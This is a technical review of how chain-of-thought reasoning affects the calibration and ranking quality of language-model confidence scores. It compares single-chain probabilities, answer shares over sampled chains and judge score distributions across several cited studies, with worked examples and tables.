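Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Six chains in ten end in A and four end in B, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer each chain reaches. The score from a single run is therefore 0.99 whichever answer it reaches, but the probability of A averaged over the chains is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.598.

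On a second question, all ten chains end in A, again with a probability of 0.99. The averaged probability of A is therefore 0.99, compared with 0.598 for the question that divided the chains. A single run gives 0.99 on both, which harms the ranking of the questions as well as the calibration, so an operator who abstains on low scores can't tell that the divided question is much riskier.

The single-chain score errs in a predictable direction:

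$$\sum_r p(r \mid x)\,\max_y p(y \mid x, r) \;\ge\; \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

The left side is the average, over many runs, of the top answer's probability after each chain. The right side is the highest probability after averaging each answer's probability over those runs. Averaging probabilities from chains that favour different answers can only lower the top probability, so the inequality holds for any model. In the divided question, the two sides are 0.99 and 0.598.

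Entropy shows how much of the uncertainty is missing. It measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss and none for a certain outcome. With capital letters for the random quantities, the uncertainty about the answer splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X, R) + I(Y; R \mid X)$$

For the divided question, the answer's total entropy is about 0.97 bits. Of this, 0.08 bits are the uncertainty that remains once the chain is written. The other 0.89 bits are the mutual information between chain and answer, which here is uncertainty about which chain the model will write. The single-chain score includes only the 0.08 bits.

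*UProp* (2025) uses the same split for AI agents, with an earlier decision in place of the chain and a later one in place of the answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses the mutual information to measure how useful a chain is, but there $Y$ stands for the correct answer. If $Y$ is the model's own answer, the mutual information doesn't measure usefulness, because it is just as large when the chain argues for a mistake.

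Sampling can estimate the averaged probability. For example, *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) takes a partly written chain, lets the model finish it 16 times and counts how often each final answer appears. The resulting shares may or may not be calibrated.

### The direct prompt gives a third probability

The score from a direct prompt can differ from the averaged probability, even though neither depends on a particular chain. The direct score comes from one computation without any reasoning, while the average depends on the chains the model would write if it reasoned. On a long multiplication, a model might give the right product a probability of 0.05 when it answers at once but reach it in nine chains out of ten.

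The accuracy gains from reasoning show that the two quantities differ. If they were equal, a model would produce each answer as often when sampled directly as when sampled after a chain of reasoning, so reasoning couldn't change the accuracy of sampled answers. The inequality above therefore doesn't guarantee that a reasoned score is higher than a direct one. In practice it usually is, as Fu and colleagues found for all seven of their models. They suggest the same cause: the model predicts its answer from both the question and its own reasoning, so convincing reasoning raises the probability of the option it supports.

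### Evidence from models that read images

As the chain converges on a conclusion, it narrows the possible answers before the model writes one. Welch and colleagues call this *implicit answer conditioning*. In their opening example, the correct measurement is 2 inches, but the model's probability for its wrong answer, 3 inches, rises sharply as the chain converges on it.

The experiments tested four vision-language models on four datasets, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. MathVista contains mathematical problems with figures, and MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level questions presented as images. OK-VQA contains questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. Oxford-IIIT Pet only requires identifying the breed of a cat or dog, so reasoning should help little.

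The table covers Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives three figures, in order, for direct answers, for the same model with a chain-of-thought prompt, and for a related model trained to reason without being prompted. "Agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | PRR, sequence probability | PRR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
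| MathVista | 63.6 / 70.4 / 80.3 | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1 / 46.0 / 56.6 | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | 55.9 / 52.1 / 56.0 | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79.3 / 76.2 / 77.2 | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |

The chain-of-thought prompt lowered the PRR of the sequence probability on every dataset, whether or not accuracy improved. The same happened with the other three models, so the ranking got worse in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The size of the drop varied widely. After reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a PRR of 0.010 on the pet photographs, barely better than random, while InternVL3-9B still had a PRR of 0.539 on OK-VQA. Calibration also got worse, with the ECE of the sequence probability rising in 13 of the 16 combinations.

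The model trained to reason had an even lower PRR than the prompted one on three of the four datasets. On MathVista, its scores were close to random although its accuracy was 80%. On the fourth dataset, MMMU-Pro-Vision, its PRR was higher, at 0.357 against 0.123 for the prompted model. Training may also contribute to pushing the probability towards 1. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) suggests that training for success on the first attempt favours models whose runs all end in the same answer. That would push even the averaged probability towards 1. In Welch and colleagues' results, however, disagreement among the trained model's sampled answers was still informative, with a PRR of 0.767 on MathVista.

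Agreement improved on the three question-answering datasets for all four models, as expected if the missing uncertainty lies between chains, but it got worse on the pet photographs for all four. A fall from 0.525 to 0.264 is too large for agreement to be called robust under reasoning, as Welch and colleagues describe it. Agreement may have got worse on the photographs because a model that misreads a photograph misreads it in every chain. Sampling more chains reveals uncertainty only where the chains differ.

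Sampling also doesn't help unless one compares the answers. Welch and colleagues tested a score, Monte Carlo sequence entropy, that samples ten answers and averages the negative logarithm of each one's probability:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P\bigl(y^{(k)} \mid x, r^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here each answer $y^{(k)}$ follows its own chain $r^{(k)}$. With reasoning, this average estimates $H(Y \mid X, R)$, which is 0.08 bits in the example, because each answer gets a high probability from its own chain. The score would therefore indicate near certainty even if ten runs split six to four. Its PRR also fell in all 16 cases, including from 0.440 to 0.279 for the 8-billion-parameter model on MathVista. The score used the same number of samples as agreement.

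In the reasoning condition, Welch and colleagues had the model reason again before it judged its answer. The PRR of these verification scores rose in six of the 16 cases and fell in ten. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose from 0.473 to 0.557 on MathVista and fell from 0.709 to 0.314 on the pet photographs.

### How much depends on the written answer?

Long chains often reach the final answer well before they end. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compares a model's trial answers during reasoning with its final answer. Across five models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first match. Some early matches may be lucky guesses, so this could overstate how early models settle on an answer. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) locates the point where the reasoning first derives the final answer. Averaged over 3,200 chains, the model's token probabilities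 shifted sharply at that point. In many chains, therefore, the answer is already in the text, sometimes several times, before the model formally states it.

The extra tokens might also matter because they give the network more computation, whatever they contain. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests this in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The experiment replaced each chain with five chains of similar length written for other questions, then recomputed the probability of the original answer. On average the probability fell for every model, so the content of the chain matters. But a chain written for another question also supports a different answer, so the test doesn't show which part of the content matters.

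Welch and colleagues examined how mentions of the answer in the chain relate to its probability. On OK-VQA, answers that appeared more often had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers alone. Something else could cause both the repetition and the confidence, such as a question that looks easy, so they also edited the chains. They masked every exact mention of the predicted answer and recomputed that answer's probability. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They kept the predicted answers fixed, so accuracy couldn't change.

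| PRR of sequence probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Original chain | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer mentions masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

These figures cover only questions where the chain contained the predicted answer, 3,900 of them on OK-VQA. On those OK-VQA questions, hiding the answer raised the PRR from 0.141 almost to the level of direct answers, while random masking raised it only to 0.210. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation because only the visible text changed.

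On MathVista, masking the answer recovered only about a fifth of the loss. A mathematical chain often implies its result without stating it, so hiding "48" conceals very little if the text still contains "12 × 4". *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which studies chains written to fit a given answer, similarly warns that a chain can still carry information about the answer after visible mentions of it are removed. Masking can also remove steps the model needs, which may be why random masking made the MathVista scores worse. Masking the answer improved PRR over random masking by similar amounts on the two datasets, 0.27 on OK-VQA and 0.23 on MathVista.

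Welch and colleagues also asked the 8-billion-parameter model to reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still visible, using 200 MathVista questions. The first answer had a log-probability clearly below zero, but from the second round onwards the values were close to zero, which means a probability close to 1. The model could copy its previous answer, so the experiment shows that copying alone can produce near-certainty, but it doesn't measure how much copying takes place in an ordinary chain.

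### Longer chains and lower confidence

After controlling for whether the answer was right, Welch and colleagues found that longer chains went with lower confidence on every measure they tested. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports the same pattern for confidence that models state in words, most clearly for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If the number of tokens caused the rise, longer chains should have higher confidence instead. Their confidence is probably lower because harder questions lead to longer chains.

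The reasoning-trained Qwen model's results also give little support to an explanation based on chain length. On the pet photographs, its chains were shorter than the prompted model's (an average of 128 tokens versus 164), yet its PRR was lower. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, its chains were ten times as long, and its PRR was higher.

Those comparisons are between questions or models, but confidence can still grow within a single chain as the text gets longer. Welch and colleagues measured this on MathVista by stopping the chain at successive points and computing the probability of the eventual answer. The probability rose as the chain went on, at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

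*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* gives a simple mathematical model of this growth in confidence. The chain starts from a first guess, later tokens tend to support it, and the language model's stated confidence increases with the share of supporting tokens. Confidence therefore rises with the length of reasoning while the chance of being right stays the same. But the mathematical model assumes that reasoning never changes the first guess, so it can't explain why reasoning improves accuracy. At best it describes questions on which the chain only justifies the answer the language model would have given anyway.

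### Why would an equal rise damage the ranking?

Welch and colleagues express their explanation as a condition on the change in score. Let $\Delta s$ be the difference between an answer's score after the chain and the same answer's score without it. Implicit answer conditioning predicts that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \text{right}] \approx \mathbb{E}[\Delta s \mid \text{wrong}]$$

They conclude that the added confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the separation gets worse. If every score rose by the same amount, their order would stay the same, and so would AUROC and PRR.

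An equal average rise can still hide large differences between individual answers. Suppose that before reasoning, the log-odds of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width $\sigma$, with means one $\sigma$ apart. The AUROC is then 0.76. Reasoning adds an amount that varies from answer to answer, with the same average for right and wrong answers and a standard deviation of $\tau$. If this amount is unrelated to the original score, the new AUROC is

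$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average rise doesn't appear in the formula at all. If the rise varies as much as the original scores, AUROC falls to 0.69, and if it varies twice as much, to 0.62.

Differences in how often the chains mention the answer are a plausible source of this variation. The conclusion may appear five times in one chain and only once in another, for stylistic reasons that have little to do with whether it is correct. Masking these mentions would remove some of the differences, which is consistent with the recovery on OK-VQA.

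Rounding can turn different scores near 1 into ties. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI work, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.9991 and 0.9997 would both round to 1. Even with full precision, the small remaining probability may depend more on alternative spellings or formats than on doubt about the answer.

Reasoning can also leave behind mistakes that are harder to detect, but the masking experiment avoids this complication because it keeps the answers fixed.

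The near-equal rise on MathVista is compatible with the larger rise for wrong answers that Fu and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Fu and colleagues compared the probability of the option chosen directly with that of the option chosen after reasoning, which may be a different option. Welch and colleagues tracked the probability of the final answer throughout. When reasoning corrects a mistake, the new answer often starts with a low probability, so its rise is large. Such cases raise the average for right answers in Welch and colleagues' measurement.

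These mechanisms can leave the ranking of right answers above wrong ones partly intact. Li and colleagues tested nine language models of up to 9 billion parameters, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A constant score of 1 would have an ECE of 50 percentage points on such a set. The answer's probability after reasoning had an ECE of 48.4 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and 43.7 on the harder MATH benchmark. The scores were therefore very close to 1, but their AUROC was still 0.61 and 0.74, respectively. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) also reports that chain-of-thought prompts substantially lower the entropy of token predictions, but that right answers still have lower entropy than wrong ones.

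### When higher confidence marks the better path

Chain-of-thought decoding makes use of the rise in confidence. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024), Wang and Zhou gave models plain questions without asking them to reason. Models usually begin with the most likely first token, which often leads straight to an answer. Wang and Zhou instead tried each of the ten most likely first tokens, then had the model continue with the most likely token at every step. Some of these paths contained step-by-step reasoning.

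To choose among the paths, they measured the gap between the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer and averaged it over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[p(\text{most likely token}_t) - p(\text{second most likely token}_t)\bigr]$$

One problem is to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. On its default path, the model answered $60 immediately, with a gap of 0.029. On another path, it worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64, with a gap of 0.994. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, 88% of the paths with the largest gap contained reasoning. Choosing the path with the largest gap raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 Large from 44% to 72%. On questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, it raised accuracy from 57% to 95%.

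These results depend on the same push towards 1 that harms the scores elsewhere. The ten paths answer the same question, but only some contain reasoning. High confidence identifies those paths, and on these tasks they are more often right. Voting works less well because most of the paths may contain the same hasty answer. On the full GSM8K test, a majority vote over ten answers sampled without a reasoning prompt scored 40.6%, compared with 63.2% for chain-of-thought decoding. An operator deciding which questions to refuse has to compare answers to different questions, and every one may come with a chain and a score near 1.

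Wang and Zhou also combined their method with a prompt to think step by step, which should make most paths contain reasoning. For PaLM-2 Large, choosing the most confident path raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 75.1% to 78.6%, while a majority vote reached 85.3%. For the smaller Mistral-7B, choosing the most confident path raised accuracy from 17.5% to 40.2%, about as much as voting did. Confidence can therefore still be informative when the prompt asks for reasoning, although some of Mistral's gain may come from avoiding paths that ignored the prompt.

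*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on other models. For Llama 3.1 8B, chain-of-thought decoding raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 36.3%. On a test of whether sentences about sport are plausible, accuracy barely changed, from 51.6% to 51.0%. Wang and Zhou had found the same on that test with PaLM-2 Large, at 58.8% and 58.0%. The gap is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because correct answers with different wording don't share a fixed set of tokens. Luo and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning and give extra weight to paths with longer reasoning. That weighting makes sense for separating reasoned paths from guesses on one question. If it were used to compare confidence between questions, it would favour the harder ones, where chains tend to be longer and confidence lower.

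## Are answer shares across many reasoning chains calibrated instead?

If the probability from one chain is too high, the natural substitute is the answer share, the fraction of many sampled chains that end in a given answer. If 14 of 20 chains end in 48, the share of 48 is 0.7. The share estimates the answer's probability averaged over chains, which a single chain can't provide, and it needs no access to logits. But if the model makes the same mistake in every chain, the wrong answer still has a share of 1.

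Small samples also make a model look more confident than it is, because whichever answer happens to come up more often counts as the leader. If a model is evenly split between two answers, for example, the leading answer's share averages 0.62 over 10 samples and 0.56 over 50.

Experiments have found answer shares that are too high, too low or accurate. The result depends largely on how the model was trained and whether it reasons before answering.

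### Why a pretrained model might be calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of when shares should be calibrated. They first group outputs by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. If a function $B$ assigns each output $z$ to a group, the model's probability for group $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

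The probability of the top group is the model's confidence, and calibration compares it with how often the top answer is right.

The next step connects calibration with training. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real text. Suppose a model's top answers have a probability of 0.7 but are right only 60% of the time. One could multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by $e^t$ and rescale so that the total is still 1. The average loss on these questions would change by

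$$\Delta L(t) = -0.6\,t + \log\left(0.7\,e^{t} + 0.3\right)$$

At $t = 0$ the slope of this function is 0.7 − 0.6, the gap between confidence and accuracy. Making $t$ slightly negative therefore lowers the loss. The best value is about −0.44, which brings the confidence down to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question. If the answers had been right 70% of the time, the slope would have been zero, and no value of $t$ would have lowered the loss because the function is convex.

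Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version, in which the adjustment may use a different $t$ for each level of confidence. They show that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such adjustment lowers its average loss on those questions. The theorem holds for any way of grouping the outputs.

It doesn't establish that any real model meets the condition. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily have learned. This is weaker than assuming the model is the best possible one. An earlier theorem about neural networks partly supports the assumption, but nobody has proved it for language models. The assumption also has to hold on each kind of question separately, such as trivia or arithmetic, not only on the pretraining text as a whole.

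Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict about its own output. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as the eventual answer it must change its probabilities from the first token onwards. Let $g_i$ be the probability that a text will end in the top answer, given its first $i$ tokens. The adjusted probability of the $i$-th token is then proportional to

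$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{t}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

When $t$ is negative, tokens lose more probability the more surely they lead to the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this correction if it has access to the $g_i$. A model that can predict which answer its text will reach therefore needs little extra computation to correct its confidence.

They simplify the condition for practical tests. A pretrained model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right, so one can check the condition without labelled answers.

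| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration is equivalent to having no loss-reducing adjustment of the top answer's probability | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker related result |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proved only that a small circuit can compute it, not that training would find it |
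| A pretrained model that can predict its own answers is calibrated | Conjectured, with experimental support |

On problems that take several steps, chain-of-thought breaks the condition. Before working through a long calculation, the model usually can't predict its final answer, so it can't tell which first tokens to make less likely. This is also why the reasoning is useful, since writing the steps would help little if the model could already predict the answer. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the answer shares to be calibrated after a chain of thought, but it doesn't predict whether they will be too high or too low.

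### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The OpenMathInstruct-2 problems are mostly competition-level, and the SimpleQA questions were chosen for their difficulty. Every prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought.

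For each question they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so lower values favour the most likely tokens. At 0.4, a 60:40 split between two one-token answers becomes 73:27, so shares sampled at different temperatures are not directly comparable. Lamb and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that a suitable temperature improves the calibration of confidence in an answer's meaning.

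Pretrained models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated in nearly every case. It made little difference whether they replied with a word or a sentence, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size, but accuracy and calibration error were not correlated in these results.

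When the same pretrained models reasoned about mathematics, their answer shares understated their accuracy. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, though only a weak plurality of chains reached it. For example, if 60% of the chains reach the right answer and the rest scatter across different wrong answers, the right answer leads on almost every problem, but its share is only 0.6. An operator who accepts only shares above 0.9 would then reject many right answers, although this is safer than trusting the near-certain score of a single chain.

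Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. No single correction would fix both errors, so an operator would need labelled answers for the kind of problem the model is being used on.

The mathematical subject matter alone can't explain the poor calibration, because the pretrained models were calibrated on the same datasets when they answered without a chain of thought. Their answer shares were presumably lower then, but matched their accuracy.

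### Can a model predict its own answers?

A further experiment tested the condition itself, using adapters on five pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each GSM8K question, extracted the final answers, and trained the adapter to produce those answers directly from the question. In the chain-of-thought case, this meant training the adapted model to give, without reasoning, the answers that the original model would have reached by reasoning, including the wrong ones.

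On 2,000 questions kept out of training, they measured how far the adapter fell short of a perfect imitation:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_{\text{adapter}}(B(z)\mid x)\bigr] - H\bigl(B(z)\mid x\bigr)$$

The first term is the adapter's loss on the model's sampled answers. The second is the entropy of those answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. A gap of zero means the adapter has learned the model's exact distribution of answers.

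Five models, each tested with three response styles, gave 15 results. When the gap was small, so was the calibration error. Both were large in the chain-of-thought results and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

This supports the theory, but less strongly than one might expect from 15 points. Most of the pattern comes from the contrast between answers with and without reasoning, and those conditions differ in many ways besides predictability. The smallest model's sentence answers are more informative, although they are only one case on one dataset, because they had both a large gap and a large calibration error without any chain of thought.

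### What further training changes

The theory covers only training that minimises cross-entropy, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example responses to instructions. Preference tuning instead trains a model to make responses people preferred more likely relative to ones they rejected, so it has no comparable tendency to match confidence to accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning. The preference-tuned version was markedly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated, as the theory predicts. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the preference-tuned version also had more training overall.

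The first version of the paper, from 2025, attributed the loss of calibration to tuning by reinforcement learning. The abstract of the 2026 conference version refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". The broader wording is safer, since most commercial instruction-tuned models go through several kinds of training and the experiments can't separate their effects.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested models on four sets of multiple-choice questions in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, and found that further training also affects the probability of a single answer token. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one option. Among models trained to reason, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral gave polarised scores. Qwen3 and two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 kept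 their probability more spread out, and were calibrated about as well as pretrained models, or better.

These exceptions show that a reasoning chain doesn't always push the answer's probability to 1. Müller and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models leave some probability on several options because their chains discuss the alternatives, while the other models settle on one answer early. They have no access to the training methods, so this remains a hypothesis. The evidence on Magistral is also weak, because its chains almost never ended by themselves, so the researchers cut them off and added a sentence telling the model to answer.

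### Two studies that favour answer shares

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, sampled 40 responses per question from 11 models on nine reasoning datasets, at a temperature of 0.4. They compared three scores. The first is the top answer's share of the responses. The second subtracts the runner-up's share from the top answer's, so a 50:49 split scores 0.01, while a 50% share against many rare answers scores close to 0.5. The third is based on the entropy of all the answers and is higher when they are less spread out.

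The table gives their Brier scores (lower is better), averaged over prompts with and without reasoning. The "token probability" score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all output tokens.

| Model | Top share | Lead over runner-up | Entropy | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.324 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.384 |
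| Olmo 7B | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.514 |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.478 |
| Olmo 7B, also preference-tuned | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.209 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | – |

All three scores based on sampling did better than token probabilities for every model that had both kinds of score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to token probabilities, because here they cover the reasoning as well as the answer. Verification scores are a stronger baseline for Codex, an older OpenAI model. With eight examples in the prompt, they reached 0.179, which is still worse than the top share.

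The top share did best for most models without preference tuning. For GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and the preference-tuned Olmo, the other two scores were slightly better. The lead over the runner-up cannot exceed the top share, so it would help with models whose top shares are too high. That would fit the overconfidence Nakkiran and colleagues found after preference tuning.

Lyu and colleagues also report that explanations before the answer make larger models better calibrated, which seems to contradict the theory. Much of the disagreement can be explained by their main measure, the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose a model answers directly with a share of 0.3 on every question and is right 30% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. After reasoning, its top answer has a share of 0.6 and is always right. The Brier score improves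 to 0.16, although the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from zero to 0.4. An improved Brier score after reasoning may therefore come entirely from higher accuracy. Similarly, the worse scores of the instruction-tuned models in the table may reflect accuracy rather than calibration.

In a separate test of GPT-3.5-turbo, more samples improved the scores on three of the four datasets, but the gains levelled off after 15 to 20 samples. Three to five samples already gave much more reliable estimates than one.

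Müller and colleagues give the most favourable assessment of answer shares. Their benchmark contains 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Of the four confidence scores they compared, they judged only answer shares well calibrated. Verification scores were often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right, and confidence stated in words clustered at a few high values. The fourth score, the product of the model's confidence in every token, fell to nearly zero on long responses.

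Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' result to longer reasoning, but Nakkiran and colleagues had tested chains of thought in instruction-tuned models and found poor calibration on mathematics. The two studies measure different things. Nakkiran and colleagues gave each question one score, the share of its top answer. Müller and colleagues scored each of the ten responses by how many of the others agreed with it, so they also counted minority answers, which get low scores. If six chains out of ten are right and the other four make different mistakes, the four wrong answers get low confidence scores, which makes the calibration look better.

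On multiple-choice questions, the model was also asked about each option separately. These scores measure how much the runs agree on whether an option is correct. Since three of the four options are wrong, a model that answered no questions and rejected every option in every run would have complete agreement and 75% accuracy.

Müller and colleagues mainly summarize calibration by the correlation between score and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when the scores are badly wrong. Suppose nine runs out of ten agree on a yes-or-no judgement, and such majorities are right only 60% of the time. The minority answer, with a score of 0.1, is then right 40% of the time. Accuracy rises with the score, so the correlation is high, but a score of 0.9 overstates accuracy by 30 points. Müller and colleagues also report calibration error and plots, so they don't base their verdict on the correlation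 alone. Their results support using answer frequency over the three alternatives more strongly than they support reading a share of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

### When many chains make the same mistake

Müller and colleagues list shared errors among the conditions that make answer frequency fail. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found many such errors on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. For the data, 53 participants in a university course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models.

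The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 0.30 without a chain-of-thought prompt and 0.22 with one. Nearly all of the improvement came from higher accuracy. The top answer was right 52% of the time without the prompt and 58% with it, while its average share fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. The shares were therefore too high in both conditions, unlike those of the pretrained models on GSM8K.

Ding tested the full-size GPT-4.1 only without a chain-of-thought prompt, and its ECE was 0.41. On 77% of the questions, at least four in five of its samples agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions and one prompt. The full-size model's ECE was again 0.41, while the mini model's was 0.34 at the same accuracy.

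With only four options, wrong answers are bound to coincide fairly often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes them coincide more. The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every question eight times. If $n$ of those answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same is

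$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five wrong answers, three of them identical, $C$ is 0.3. Switching reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons (two models on five datasets). For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. The rise could have occurred because reasoning leaves errors on fewer and probably harder questions. But when Althoubi compared only questions on which both modes made at least two mistakes, $C$ still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

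This doesn't contradict the scattered errors that Nakkiran and colleagues found in pretrained models. Althoubi compared two modes of a model that had extensive training after pretraining. The mode without reasoning probably still wrote out some steps, since the study's models without reasoning solved 84–90% of the MATH-500 problems in a single attempt.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that agreement among a few samples could not identify the hard science questions on which a majority vote lowers accuracy.

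Answer shares still rank answers well in Althoubi's data. On MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement for the smaller model was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on. On the other four datasets together, it was 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with it on. The larger model's AUROC was also lower with reasoning on, but by less. The evidence for a decline is weak, because agreement ranked answers better without reasoning on only three of the five datasets, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped on all five. Reasoning also reduced the proportion of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average, so a wrong answer could have a large share on far fewer questions.

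## What is lost when a task needs graded scores rather than yes or no?

In the experiments so far, each question had a right answer, and the score had to indicate whether the model had found it. In other tasks, the score is the output. A model that grades essays has to show which of two good essays is slightly better. A search engine should rank a passage that answers a query fully above one that answers it in part. If 60 people in 100 read a sentence one way and 40 read it another way, a model that stands in for them should reproduce that split. These tasks use intermediate probabilities and the probabilities of options the model didn't choose, and reasoning tends to shrink those parts of the distribution.

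### Judging text by its average score

Developers often have one language model grade the output of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge writes a score, say from 1 to 9, and the software usually keeps only that number. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this practice with using the probabilities of all nine scores. If the judge gives score $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the written score is the mode, the $k$ with the highest probability. The alternative is the mean:

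$$\bar{k} = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p_k$$

Suppose a judge gives one essay a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another essay a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6. The essays tie if scored by the mode, which is 7 for both, but the first ranks higher if they are scored by the mean, with 7.4 against 6.9.

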